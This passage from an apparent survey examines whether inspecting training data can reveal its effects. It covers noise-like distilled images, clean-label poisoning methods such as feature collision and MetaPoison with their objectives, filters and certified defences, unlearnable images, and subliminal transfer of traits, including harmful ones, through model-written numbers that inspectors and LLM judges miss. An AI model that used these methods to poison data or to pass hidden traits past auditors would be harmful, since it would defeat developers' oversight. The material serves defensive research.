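One random real photograph per class gave 64.3%. The blobs were slightly better training material than real photographs for the model used to make them, and about half as good for the others. Recognisable content seems to matter most when the images have to work on a model other than the one used to make them.

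### Noise as material for knowledge distillation

In knowledge distillation, the teacher's outputs supply the information the student learns, so the training images need not contain it. The student can learn to imitate the teacher on whatever pictures the developer has. *What Makes a Good Dataset for Knowledge Distillation?* (Frank and Davis, 2024) tested abstract computer graphics, randomly arranged coloured shapes, and noise in which every pixel had an independent random colour. The table shows the accuracy of students whose teachers were trained on three collections of real photographs. One of these, Tiny ImageNet, has 200 classes.

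| Images used to train the student | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher's own training images | 95.98% | 78.35% | 67.14% |
| Abstract graphics | 94.02% | 73.27% | 56.89% |
| Coloured shapes | 92.08% | 66.02% | 28.03% |
| Pure noise | 69.24% | 22.09% | 5.37% |
| Photographs of aircraft | 11.39% | 23.01% | 11.31% |

A student that had seen only abstract graphics could classify photographs of frogs and lorries almost as well as its teacher. Pure noise worked much less well, and Frank and Davis do not recommend it. *Neighbourhood Distillation* (2020) found that noise could transfer the behaviour of small pieces of a network but not of a whole deep network at once. Without random distortion and blending of the images during training, a student trained on abstract graphics reached only 31.84% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

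The aircraft photographs in the bottom row were real and recognisable, but the CIFAR-10 teacher put nearly all of them into a few classes, so the student got little information about how the teacher treats the other classes. Frank and Davis then made small adversarial alterations to the photographs so that the teacher would sort them into more classes, and the student's accuracy rose from 11.39% to 88.14%. The student's accuracy depended on how fully the images sampled the teacher's behaviour, which a person cannot see by looking at them.

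*IDeaL* (Yavuz, Sarıyıldız and Larlus, 2026) extended the approach to four teachers at once, all trained on ImageNet. The student learned to reproduce the teachers' internal descriptions of each image, and the researchers then trained a simple classifier on those descriptions with real, labelled photographs. When the student learned from a million images, accuracy was 22.6% for noise, 66.9% for random overlapping shapes and 83.2% for real photographs. Some of the score for noise may come from the labelled photographs used to train the classifier. Adjusting the shapes so that the teachers responded to them in more varied ways raised accuracy to 78.2%. With only 1,000 images, the adjusted shapes did slightly better than photographs, at 74.1% against 72.6%.

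Auditors who inspect the images may be inspecting the wrong thing, because what a student learns from a teacher's responses to coloured shapes depends mainly on the teacher. The same concern arises with hidden traits in model-written text.

### Rejecting anything that looks like noise

A defender of inspection could reply that rejecting whatever looks like noise would deal with much of this, since no competent inspector would approve a folder of static presented as animal photographs. This rule is sensible for ordinary photograph collections, which rarely need noise, and it would stop some real attacks. Wang and colleagues demonstrated one such attack by changing their objective so that one training step on the synthetic images would make an already trained classifier mistake one class for another while still getting the rest right. On CIFAR-10, this did far more damage than using real photographs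 with wrong labels.

Noise-like datasets show that a model can learn from examples in which a human reader finds no meaning. They don't show that natural-looking data is unsafe, because these images don't look natural and an inspector would reject them at once. Most of these datasets are also harmless, so a rule of rejecting unrecognisable data risks throwing away useful material. A developer who deliberately trains a student model on abstract shapes could not use the rule at all.

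Newer distilled images are often recognisable, which helps the defender in one way but also makes the rule less informative. In *A Comprehensive Study on Dataset Distillation*, the two methods with the most recognisable images were also the most accurate on CIFAR-10 at ten images per class, so images that are easier to recognise are often more useful for training. In the 2025 experiments, however, storing the images in layers turned incoherent patterns into fairly realistic pictures and changed accuracy on the original model by only 1.5 percentage points. An inspector applying the rule would probably have rejected the patterns and passed the pictures, although both trained that model almost equally well.

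## Poisoned images that look normal and are correctly labelled

An inspector who rejects images that look like noise will still accept an ordinary photograph of a dog labelled "dog". Clean-label poisoning exploits this. The attacker alters photographs slightly, so that they still look normal and their labels are still correct, but a model trained on them makes an error that the attacker chose in advance.

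Other kinds of poisoning leave signs an inspector can look for. In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels and leaves the pictures alone, so an inspector who compares the two can find, for example, a dog labelled "fish". In a conventional backdoor attack, the trigger is a visible patch on some of the training pictures, which may also have false labels. *HalluProbe* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, notes that filters for inconsistent labels work less well on clean-label poisoning.

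Most research on clean-label poisoning concerns attacks without a trigger. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, define these attacks by four traits. The attacker keeps the alterations small, adds no trigger at any stage, changes no labels, and leaves the model's overall performance intact. Researchers call the altered pictures "poisons", and the class they come from is the "base class". The "target" is the picture that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The attacker may not need access to the dataset. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, point out that someone could post the poisons online and wait for a program that gathers training data to collect them.

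### Feature collision

The earlier layers of an image classifier turn a picture x into a list of numbers, its internal features φ(x), and the last layer uses those numbers to choose a class. In transfer learning, a developer takes a network that someone else has trained, freezes the earlier layers, and trains only a new last layer on their own pictures.

Feature collision, the method that Shafahi and colleagues introduced, relies on the fact that two pictures can look quite different and still have nearly the same internal features. The attacker starts with a base picture b, say a dog, and a target t, say a fish, and looks for a picture x that minimises

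‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

The first term is small when the network's internal features for x are close to those for the fish. The second is small when the pixels of x are close to those of the dog, so that a person sees a dog and labels it "dog". β sets the weight of the second term. A low β makes the collision easier but allows more visible distortion.

The gradient shows why a correct label does not help. If only the last layer is being trained with the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient for the weights belonging to class c is

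(P_c − y_c) φ(x)

where P_c is the probability that the model gives to class c, and y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The pixels affect this result only through φ(x). A poisoned dog with the features of the fish therefore has almost the same gradient signal as the fish photograph itself with the label "dog". An inspector would catch the mislabelled fish at once, but the poison has the same effect without any false label. The attack in fact depends on correct labelling, because a poison that someone mislabelled "fish" would only confirm what the network already does with those features.

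### The first experiments

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that classified photographs as dogs or fish, using 900 training photographs of each and retraining only the last layer. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target and one poisoned image added to the training set. The retrained network misclassified the target every time, with a median confidence of 99.6%. An earlier method had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. Accuracy on other test pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the attack either.

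An inspector would describe the original dog photograph and its poisoned version the same way and give them the same label, but only the poisoned version changes the network's answer for a particular fish. A training example can therefore pass every visual and label check and still change one chosen prediction.

The 100% rate is partly due to the set-up. The last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example exactly, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say such a high rate is not generally possible.

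Poisoning was much harder when Shafahi and colleagues retrained all the layers of a small network on CIFAR-10. A single poison failed because training changed the earlier layers until the poison's features looked like those of its own class again, while the target's features stayed where they were. To keep the poison's features close to the target's, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each poison and used many poisons made from different base pictures. With 50 poisons, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog. An inspector might notice the faint copy. The researchers thought that people would probably miss it at 30% opacity, at least if they did not know the target or see the poisons side by side, but that it was noticeable at 50%.

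### Networks the attacker has not seen

Shafahi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the network and its weights. This is realistic when a developer builds on a public model, but not when the developer keeps the model private. The assumption matters because images whose features collide in one network may not collide in another.

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, replaced the collision with a looser condition. They used several poisons p₁, …, p_k to surround the target in feature space, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs:

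φ(t) = c₁φ(p₁) + … + c_kφ(p_k), with every c_j ≥ 0 and the c_j adding up to 1

When this holds, any last layer that puts all the poisons in their labelled class must put the target there too, because the last layer compares scores that are linear in the features. If "ship" scores higher than every other class at each poison, it also scores higher at any weighted average of the poisons. The condition lets the poisons lie some distance from the target, which gives the attack a better chance of working on a network with slightly different features.

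Zhu and colleagues tried to make networks label a chosen picture of a frog as a ship by altering five pictures of ships, which made up 1% of the data used to retrain the last layer. They report success rates of over 50% on some networks the attacker had no access to, and close to 50% on others. Feature collision never exceeded 50% under the same conditions. It also left more visible evidence, since some poisons made from pictures of hooks showed the tail of the target fish. Transfer was less reliable when the developer retrained every layer, and one network with an unusual design remained very difficult to poison.

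Neither method had worked on a network trained from scratch, which has no existing features to collide with. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) solved this with a two-level objective like the one used in dataset distillation. The inner level trains a network on the clean data plus the poisons, and the outer level adjusts the poisons so that the trained network misclassifies the target. The method averages over many networks at different stages of training so that the poisons do not depend on one set of weights.

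With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, attacks on networks trained from scratch succeeded 40% to 90% of the time, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision attacks never succeeded in the same setting. The poisons often worked on network designs other than the one used to make them. On a commercial Google service whose models and training were undisclosed, over 15% of attacks succeeded with 0.5% of the data poisoned. The poisons were not near the target in the networks' internal features, so a filter that checks only for collisions could miss them.

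### Results under standard conditions

The early studies used different networks, datasets and limits on how far an image could change, so their attacks were hard to compare and may have looked stronger than they were. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, first reproduced four attacks under roughly their original conditions, then tested six under the same conditions as each other. They chose targets at random, used 100 trials for each test on CIFAR-10, and let each pixel change by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels. The table gives the success rates.

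| Attack | Original conditions | Known network, last layer trained | Unseen network, last layer trained | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.33% |
| Surrounding the target | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.67% |
| Surrounding the target, centred version | – | 85% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Gradient matching | – | – | – | 26% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1% |
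| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.67% |

The centred version places the target near the middle of the poisons' features. Gradient matching aligns the poisons' combined gradient with the gradient of the target under the wrong label. The two backdoor attacks hide the trigger during training and show it only when the attacker uses the model.

Ordinary training practices account for some of the difference. Developers often crop and flip pictures at random during training, and this alone cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51%. The attacks also depend heavily on the exact target picture. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the researchers flipped the target left to right, which suggests it would be a poor way to stop a model from recognizing a real object seen from many angles.

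Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that some supposedly clean poisons were visibly damaged, including a cat that had become unrecognisable. De Gaspari and colleagues agree that the original penalty on pixel changes is not always enough to keep poisons looking clean. A careful inspector might therefore have caught some of the best-known examples. The dog-and-fish result still stands, because Shafahi and colleagues repeated it with each pixel limited to a change of 2 levels out of 255 and again succeeded every time. The centred attack also reached 85% under the benchmark's limit.

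The benchmark gives good reason to doubt that an attacker could reliably poison an unknown network, but less reason to doubt attacks on public networks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) replies that existing attacks still succeed in many scenarios and that stronger ones may follow. Recent results in *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) support this. The tests largely followed the benchmark's procedure, using 500 poisoned images with changes limited to 8 to 22 brightness levels. Without a defence, the centred attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials on CIFAR-10, gradient matching in 75% to 100%, and feature collision in 15% to 35%. The attacker knew the pretrained features in the centred and feature collision attacks, and the network's design and training procedure in gradient matching.

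Clean-label backdoors have also improved. *HalluProbe* describes them as stealthier but generally weaker than backdoors with false labels. However, the four recent ones that Han and colleagues tested succeeded on roughly 90% to 94% of pictures carrying the trigger when 1% of the training set was poisoned.

### Automated filters

A program can look for signs that people cannot see. One well-known filter, Deep k-NN, removes a training picture if most of its nearest neighbours in a network's feature space have a different label. This suits clean-label poisoning, in which a poisoned picture correctly labelled "dog" may sit among pictures of fish in that space. De Gaspari and colleagues extended the idea by comparing statistics from many layers of the network with the average for each class. They report that most of the poisons their filter missed would not have worked anyway.

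SAGE, a program by Han and colleagues, starts from a few examples that an expert has already checked. On CIFAR-10, these were 20 clean pictures (two from each class) and two confirmed poisons. SAGE compares every other training picture with these 22 and removes those that most resemble the poisons. It found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average and cut the success of the three triggerless attacks to 5% or less, while discarding under 2% of the training data. Another filter, EPIC, did about as well against gradient matching but discarded around 40% of the dataset.

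The method did less well elsewhere. On Tiny ImageNet it found only about half the poisons, although this was enough to cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%. The four clean-label backdoors still succeeded between 13% and 46% of the time. The filter FLARE cut all four rates to about 10% or less, but the resulting models classified only about half of ordinary test pictures correctly.

SAGE also needs someone to find the first poisons. Han and colleagues note that this takes slow forensic work, since 48 professional inspectors missed most such images in an earlier experiment. An auditor who already suspects a particular prediction could instead use influence scores to look for the training examples behind it. Han and colleagues also did not test an attacker who knows about the defence and deliberately varies the poisons.

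### Guarantees that do not depend on appearance

A certified defence does not try to find the poisons. It proves that a given number of them cannot change a prediction, whatever they look like. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, published the first such defence against general poisoning:

1. Divide the training data into separate parts by a fixed rule.
2. Train one classifier on each part.
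3. Let the classifiers vote on each new picture.

An added picture reaches only one classifier, so it can change at most one vote. If 100 classifiers vote 70 to 30 for "fish" over "dog", an attacker must change at least 20 votes to produce a tie, so 19 added pictures cannot change the result. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the guarantee extends to backdoors if the trigger would not work without poisoned training data.

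The guarantees are small compared with the attacks. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of test images against more than 500 added images on MNIST, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, where attackers in the experiments often used 500. Splitting the data into more parts limits the attacker, but also makes each classifier worse because it trains on less data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a limit on how much poisoning any method could withstand. If the conjecture is right, splitting the data and voting comes within a constant factor of that limit when the classifiers learn as efficiently as possible from little data.

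Clean-label attackers can change each picture only slightly, which could allow a stronger guarantee against them. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, used this limit by combining voting with random noise. This strengthened the guarantee substantially on MNIST when the permitted change was small, but when that change was doubled, the guarantee was almost the same as for an attacker who could alter the pictures without limit. The method also required 10,000 classifiers for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) gives the first general method for certifying ordinary training exactly. Earlier methods for neural networks could fail to certify a prediction that was safe.

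### Images that look informative but teach little

People can also make small alterations to photographs to keep others from training models on them. Researchers call the results unlearnable images. They look like good training material to a person, but a model trained on them performs badly on unaltered pictures.

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, made them by adding noise that lowers the training loss, the opposite of what an adversarial example does. Writing δ for the noise on a picture x with label y, they minimised

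L(w, x + δ, y)

over both the weights w and the noise δ, allowing each pixel to change by at most 8 levels out of 255. The noise gives the model an easy way to get the label right. Once the loss is near zero, the gradient signal is near zero too, and the model has little reason to learn what the picture shows. Ordinary test pictures lack the noise, so the shortcut does not help there.

Training one common network on CIFAR-10 pictures altered in this way reduced its test accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%. Random guessing would give 10%. Three other network designs fell to between 19% and 29%. Noise chosen to raise the loss did not have this effect when the researchers computed it separately for each picture, so the direction of the alteration mattered as well as its size.

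Inspectors who count the examples that look useful can therefore overestimate what a model will learn. Suppose a developer adds thousands of photographs of pedestrians at night to improve a driving system. An inspector could confirm that the pictures are varied and correctly labelled, but if someone had made them unlearnable, the system might barely improve at recognising pedestrians at night.

How well the protection works depends on the training method. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) reports that adversarial training, in which the developer deliberately adds harmful noise to pictures during training, breaks the original protection, and it proposes noise that withstands it better. Other researchers have tried to remove the protection by compressing the pictures, and *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) is a more recent work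 on countermeasures. *DiffUE* (2026) strengthens the protection by altering the content of pictures at a higher level than individual pixels, and reports better resistance to attempts to recover the information. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) describes work that proves an upper limit on the accuracy a model can reach from protected data. The protection may be less effective against pretrained networks, since *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of such protections, lists a recent paper on the vulnerability of unlearnable images to pretraining.

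## Traits passed on through model outputs that never mention them

Unlike the altered photographs in the earlier experiments, text from a language model can contain a hidden signal without anyone tampering with it. A model with an unusual trait makes slightly different choices from a model without it, even when writing about something unrelated, and another model can acquire the trait by training on that text. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026.

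### The number-sequence experiment

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give a language model a system prompt, which is a standing instruction that it reads before each conversation. The prompt might say that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue many short sequences of numbers. Given 145, 267, 389, it might add 412, 533, 654.
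3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining sequences, without the cat prompt, and ask this student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, by Nief, Fu and colleagues, gives the example reply "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Other versions of the experiment used code or written reasoning instead of numbers, or gave the teacher its trait by fine-tuning instead of a prompt. Harmful behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

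The filter in step 3 leaves no words, so an inspector who reads the dataset sees only lists of numbers. Cloud and colleagues also showed the data to LLM judges, and they put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could work out the trait. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that neither method identified the trait, although a model could acquire it by training on the sequences.

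When Cloud and colleagues trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4o, which belongs to a different model family, the student acquired almost none of the trait. Shuffling the numbers within each answer also destroyed the signal. This suggests that the signal depends on the order of the numbers as well as how often each one appears, so counting them would probably miss part of it.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download, they found it for only four animals: cat, penguin, panda and phoenix.

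### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why the student should start from the same weights as the teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026) restate its core in a few lines of *Quantum Subliminal Learning*.

Let w₀ be the shared starting weights and w₀ + d the teacher's weights, where d is a small step. Let f(w, x) be the list of outputs that a model with weights w gives for input x, and let J be the table of rates at which each output responds to each weight at w₀. For a small d, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by approximately

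f(w₀ + d, x) − f(w₀, x) ≈ J d

The student starts at w₀ and tries to match the teacher, so its loss is half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient of this loss at w₀ is approximately −JᵀJ d, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore moves the student's weights by

s ≈ η JᵀJ d

The dot product of this step with d shows whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction:

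d · s ≈ η d · (JᵀJ d) = η ‖J d‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the dot product of the student's first step with the teacher's step is positive or zero for any input. The same holds for an average over many inputs. The dot product is zero only if J d is zero, meaning that the teacher's change of weights has no effect on the outputs for those inputs.

The link to a trait comes from how the teacher acquired it. Suppose the teacher took one small gradient step on a loss that is low when a model prefers owls. Its step d points in the direction that lowers this owl loss fastest. To a first approximation, the student's step cannot raise the owl loss either, because its dot product with d is non-negative. The student's training data do not need to mention owls for this to hold, because the data matter only through J.

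Language models use a different loss, which compares probabilities. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding step for a model whose only trainable part is one added list of numbers. The step is proportional to F d, where the Fisher matrix F measures how strongly each change in those numbers alters the model's predictions. The dot product of d with F d cannot be negative either.

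The two-weight model from the earlier example, f(x) = w·x, illustrates the theorem. The teacher and student both start at (0, 0), the teacher has moved to (1, 2), and the learning rate is 0.1. The approximation is exact here because the model is linear.

| Input | Teacher's output | Student's step | Dot product with (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| (1, −1) | −1 | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.1 |
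| (2, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

On the second input, the student's first weight falls, although the teacher's rose. A behaviour that depended only on that weight would move away from the teacher's, even though the dot product is positive. The theorem therefore guarantees only the overall direction of the step, not that every behaviour moves toward the teacher's. On the third input, the student learns nothing, because the teacher's output is the same as the starting model's.

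This guarantee does not hold for a student that starts at a different point. If the student starts at (3, 0) and trains on the input (1, 0), its prediction is 3 and the teacher's output is 1. Its step is (−0.2, 0), which has a dot product of −0.2 with the teacher's step.

The theorem does not fully describe a real experiment. Zhang and Chen point out that it concerns only the first step of training. Every later step starts from different weights and so has a different J, and these steps are not guaranteed to move the student in the teacher's direction. The approximation also fails if the teacher has moved far from the shared start. Even where the theorem applies, the dot product may be too small to change the student's answers noticeably. In the number-sequence experiment, the student also sees sampled numbers instead of the teacher's full outputs, and a filter has removed some of those numbers.

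### Training beyond the first step

In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested whether the student keeps moving in the teacher's direction. They used a small network with 13 outputs, ten for the digits 0 to 9 and three with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits using the first ten. The student, which had the same starting weights, was trained only on images of random noise to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs.

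Over 100 runs, the students classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55.28%, although they had never trained on a digit or a digit label. Random guessing would give about 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient for matching the teacher with the gradient for recognising digits. The two had a positive dot product on about 78% of steps but were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The researchers then removed the part of each step that pointed towards better digit recognition. Accuracy fell to 10.14%, while the student matched the teacher's three outputs just as well as before. A slight but persistent alignment between the gradients therefore accounted for the transfer in this network. A developer who monitored only the training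 loss would not have known whether the student was acquiring the trait.

The paper also tested liminal training, a published countermeasure that keeps the student's outputs close to the original model's early in training and then gradually relaxes this constraint. It reduced accuracy only to 48.97%.

Zhang and Chen tested whether a student picks up a trait when the outputs it copies reveal little about it. They trained a teacher to read digits correctly but to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing. The student started from a model without this fault and copied only the teacher's digit outputs for pictures of digits. Two small convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on essentially none of the confusion. In a narrow network of a simpler design, the student made the error about 41% as often as the teacher, and wider versions passed on less. A simulated quantum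 network passed on about 95%. A shared starting point is therefore not enough to transfer a trait that barely affects the outputs the student copies.

The amount of data matters too. The experiments with number sequences typically use between 10,000 and 30,000 examples, and Chen, Ding and colleagues investigated why. They gave the teacher its trait by adding a known list of numbers to its internal activations, the values that pass between its layers. The student could learn only a list of the same kind, so the researchers could compare the two directly. Students trained on the teacher's full probabilities for each next token recovered the list almost exactly from a few hundred sequences, while students trained only on the tokens the teacher chose recovered it much less accurately, even from tens of thousands.

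Chen and colleagues conclude that a small dataset is enough to identify the trait and that extra examples mainly average out the randomness of sampling. New answers to old prompts helped as much as new prompts did. An auditor should therefore be more cautious about a dataset that includes a teacher's full probabilities, because the student may need far fewer examples to learn a trait.

### Rival explanations

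The theorem gives a reason for the student to move towards the teacher, but it does not identify which features of the numbers matter or what changes inside the student. Researchers have proposed three main answers for language models.

Zur and colleagues suggested in 2025 that entangled tokens cause these traits to pass from teacher to student. A language model calculates scores for its whole vocabulary from a much shorter list of internal values, so it cannot adjust every token's score independently. Raising the probability of "owl" may also raise that of an unrelated number such as 087. A teacher model that favors owls would write 087 more often, and training a student model to do the same would make it more likely to say "owl". If this were the whole explanation, an inspector could in principle find the numbers entangled with each animal and count how often they appear in the training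 data.

Two findings count against that. Schrodi and colleagues removed the entangled tokens from the training data and still found transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report that a student that prefers cats never says "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal. If training had only made the word more probable, it would have affected that answer too.

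Schrodi and colleagues attributed the effect to divergent tokens, which occur at the few positions in a sequence where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. These tokens provide most of the signal, and when the researchers excluded them from the student's training, the transfer disappeared. An inspector cannot recognise a divergent token by reading, because the dataset contains only the number that one teacher wrote, not what the others would have written.

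Blank and colleagues accept that this may show where the signal is, but they argue that it does not explain how a few numbers produce a preference for cats. They explain this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They calculated the teacher's vector as the average difference between its activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. As the student trained, its activations shifted in a direction increasingly similar to that of the teacher's vector. Students trained on a neutral teacher's numbers showed little of this shift.

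Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all transfer of the trait, even with the cat prompt still in place. Adding the vector to a teacher without the prompt caused the trait to transfer. Cancelling the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half its preference for the trait.

This account can explain how numbers transmit a meaningful trait. A steering vector has some effects that a reader would recognise, such as talk of cats, and others that are specific to the model, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. Filtering the data removes only the recognisable effects. The student learns the vector because it helps to predict the numbers, and so acquires the recognisable effects too. Another model would probably not share the model-specific effects, which would explain why transfer between model families usually fails.

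The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues tested preferences for 16 animals and found that students generally learned the ones that a steering vector could produce in the model. Steering failed completely for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, and students learned none of these preferences.

Hadley and Gultepe, by contrast, found that the student imitated the teacher's steering vector only when they had used that vector to give the teacher its trait. When they used a prompt instead, the student acquired the preference at least as strongly, but its activations showed no similar match. Part of the disagreement may be due to how the two groups calculated the teacher's vector. Blank and colleagues used the effect of the cat prompt, while Hadley and Gultepe used requests to talk about cats. This difference does not obviously explain why Hadley and Gultepe could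 not reproduce the preference by training a steering vector on a prompted teacher's numbers.

Hadley and Gultepe also tested whether the link between a trait and the numbers is meaningful or an accident of the model's weights. A knowledgeable enough reader could hope to find a meaningful link, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. They reasoned that noise should weaken a meaningful link but strengthen an accidental one. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large in a small Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model. They say this does not prove that noise is the only cause. Still, it is evidence that better knowledge of cats, owls or numbers would not help an inspector much.

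### How much depends on the training method

Nief and colleagues present the strongest case that subliminal learning is a quirk of one training method. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA at many different ranks, using 10,000 sequences for each dataset. The preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Transfer weakened or disappeared when the rank was much lower or higher, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the model's weights. A preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

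The system prompt mattered as much as the rank. Qwen's default prompt identifies the model as Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. The table shows how often rank-32 students of a wolf-loving teacher named a wolf, by the prompt used in fine-tuning and the prompt used in testing. The original model named a wolf 8.9% of the time.

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with the Qwen prompt | Tested with a ChatGPT prompt | Tested with an empty prompt |
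|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

The student trained with the Qwen prompt named a wolf about half the time when tested with the same prompt, but little more often than the original model when the test prompt was empty. The test prompt also has an effect of its own. For example, the 19.9% for the ChatGPT prompt is barely above the 18.8% from students fine-tuned with an empty prompt.

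Nief and colleagues traced much of the effect to the word "Qwen" in the prompt. Switching on the added LoRA weights only at that word recovered most of the preference for cats and eagles, while switching them on everywhere else produced very little. The student seems to associate the trait with words that appeared in every training example, and to show it when those words appear in a prompt.

The results from Nief and colleagues make a strong case that transfer in these models is fragile. Transfer still matters, because LoRA is common in commercial fine-tuning services and a matched prompt produced a preference as high as 95.7%. The basic phenomenon also does not depend on LoRA, since the small digit-recognition networks acquired the teacher's ability without it. The test counts only replies that contain the target word, so it misses related answers such as "wolverine", which students of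 a wolf-loving teacher often gave. Nief and colleagues also could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues had found the most consistent effects, because OpenAI does not publish its method.

Blank and colleagues independently found no transfer under full fine-tuning in three language models. Transfer appeared with Adam and similar methods, which adjust the step size separately for each weight, but not with plain gradient descent, even though the student's loss fell about as far. Under plain gradient descent, a small number of LoRA weights with very large gradients dominated each step and masked the signal. Another group has reported transfer with plain gradient descent after careful tuning, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce it.

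Researchers sometimes find transfer after changing the settings of an experiment that showed none. Nief and colleagues found no transfer in Llama 3.1. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 sequences and tuned the training settings separately for each model and type of teacher. Their Llama-3.1-8B students named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts argue in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that the trait is in the data even when the student fails to learn it. Suppose someone gives the original, untrained model a candidate prompt and measures its loss in predicting the teacher's sequences. Averaged over everything the teacher might write, the loss is lowest for the teacher's own prompt. Under mild conditions no other prompt does equally well, so in theory the sequences identify the prompt. Using SALVE, a method that searches for such a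 prompt, Hu and colleagues recovered prompts naming the right animal from datasets that had barely changed the students trained on them.

The researchers concluded that the usual fine-tuning method was poorly suited to learning the effects of the teacher's prompt, and tried two changes. First, they added 16 meaningless tokens, such as random emojis, to the student's system prompt in both training and testing, to give the student more places to store the trait. Second, they trained only the embedding matrix, the table that converts each token into numbers when it enters the model. Both changes strengthened transfer and produced it in two Llama-3 models that had shown almost none. Training only the table at the other end of the model, which converts internal values back into tokens, had no comparable effect.

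The second change does not use LoRA, so LoRA is not the only way to produce transfer in a language model. However, few developers would train only the embedding matrix, and Hu and colleagues did not show transfer under ordinary full fine-tuning. The main implication for auditors is that if one student trained on a dataset shows no trait, another student trained differently on the same data may still acquire it.

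Mixing in other data weakens the effect. As Hu and colleagues replaced more of a dataset with numbers unconnected to the animal, the student's preference for that animal fell. A developer who adds a small amount of model-written text to a large, varied dataset therefore probably faces less risk than these experiments suggest.

### Preference data

In the number-sequence experiments, the teacher writes the training data. A model can also influence another model by choosing between texts it did not write. Developers often train models on preference data, in which each example contains two answers to the same request and a label marking the better one. Training makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

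In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student model write five number sequences for each request. A second copy of the same model acted as judge, with a system prompt saying that it loved a certain animal. They scored each sequence by how much more probable it was for the judge with the animal prompt than with a neutral one. They then labelled the highest-scoring sequence as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trained the student on these pairs.

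Magistrali and colleagues describe each label as one bit of information. Choosing the best and worst of five sequences can convey up to about 4.3 bits, still far less than a teacher can convey by writing the whole sequence. An inspector who read the pairs could not call any label wrong, since neither list of random numbers is better than the other.

The researchers also trained students with every label reversed to check that the labels caused the change. The table shows the percentage of 50 questions on which each student gave the target animal a higher probability than a control student did. A result of 50% would mean no overall difference.

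| Judge's animal | Original labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 80% | 2% |
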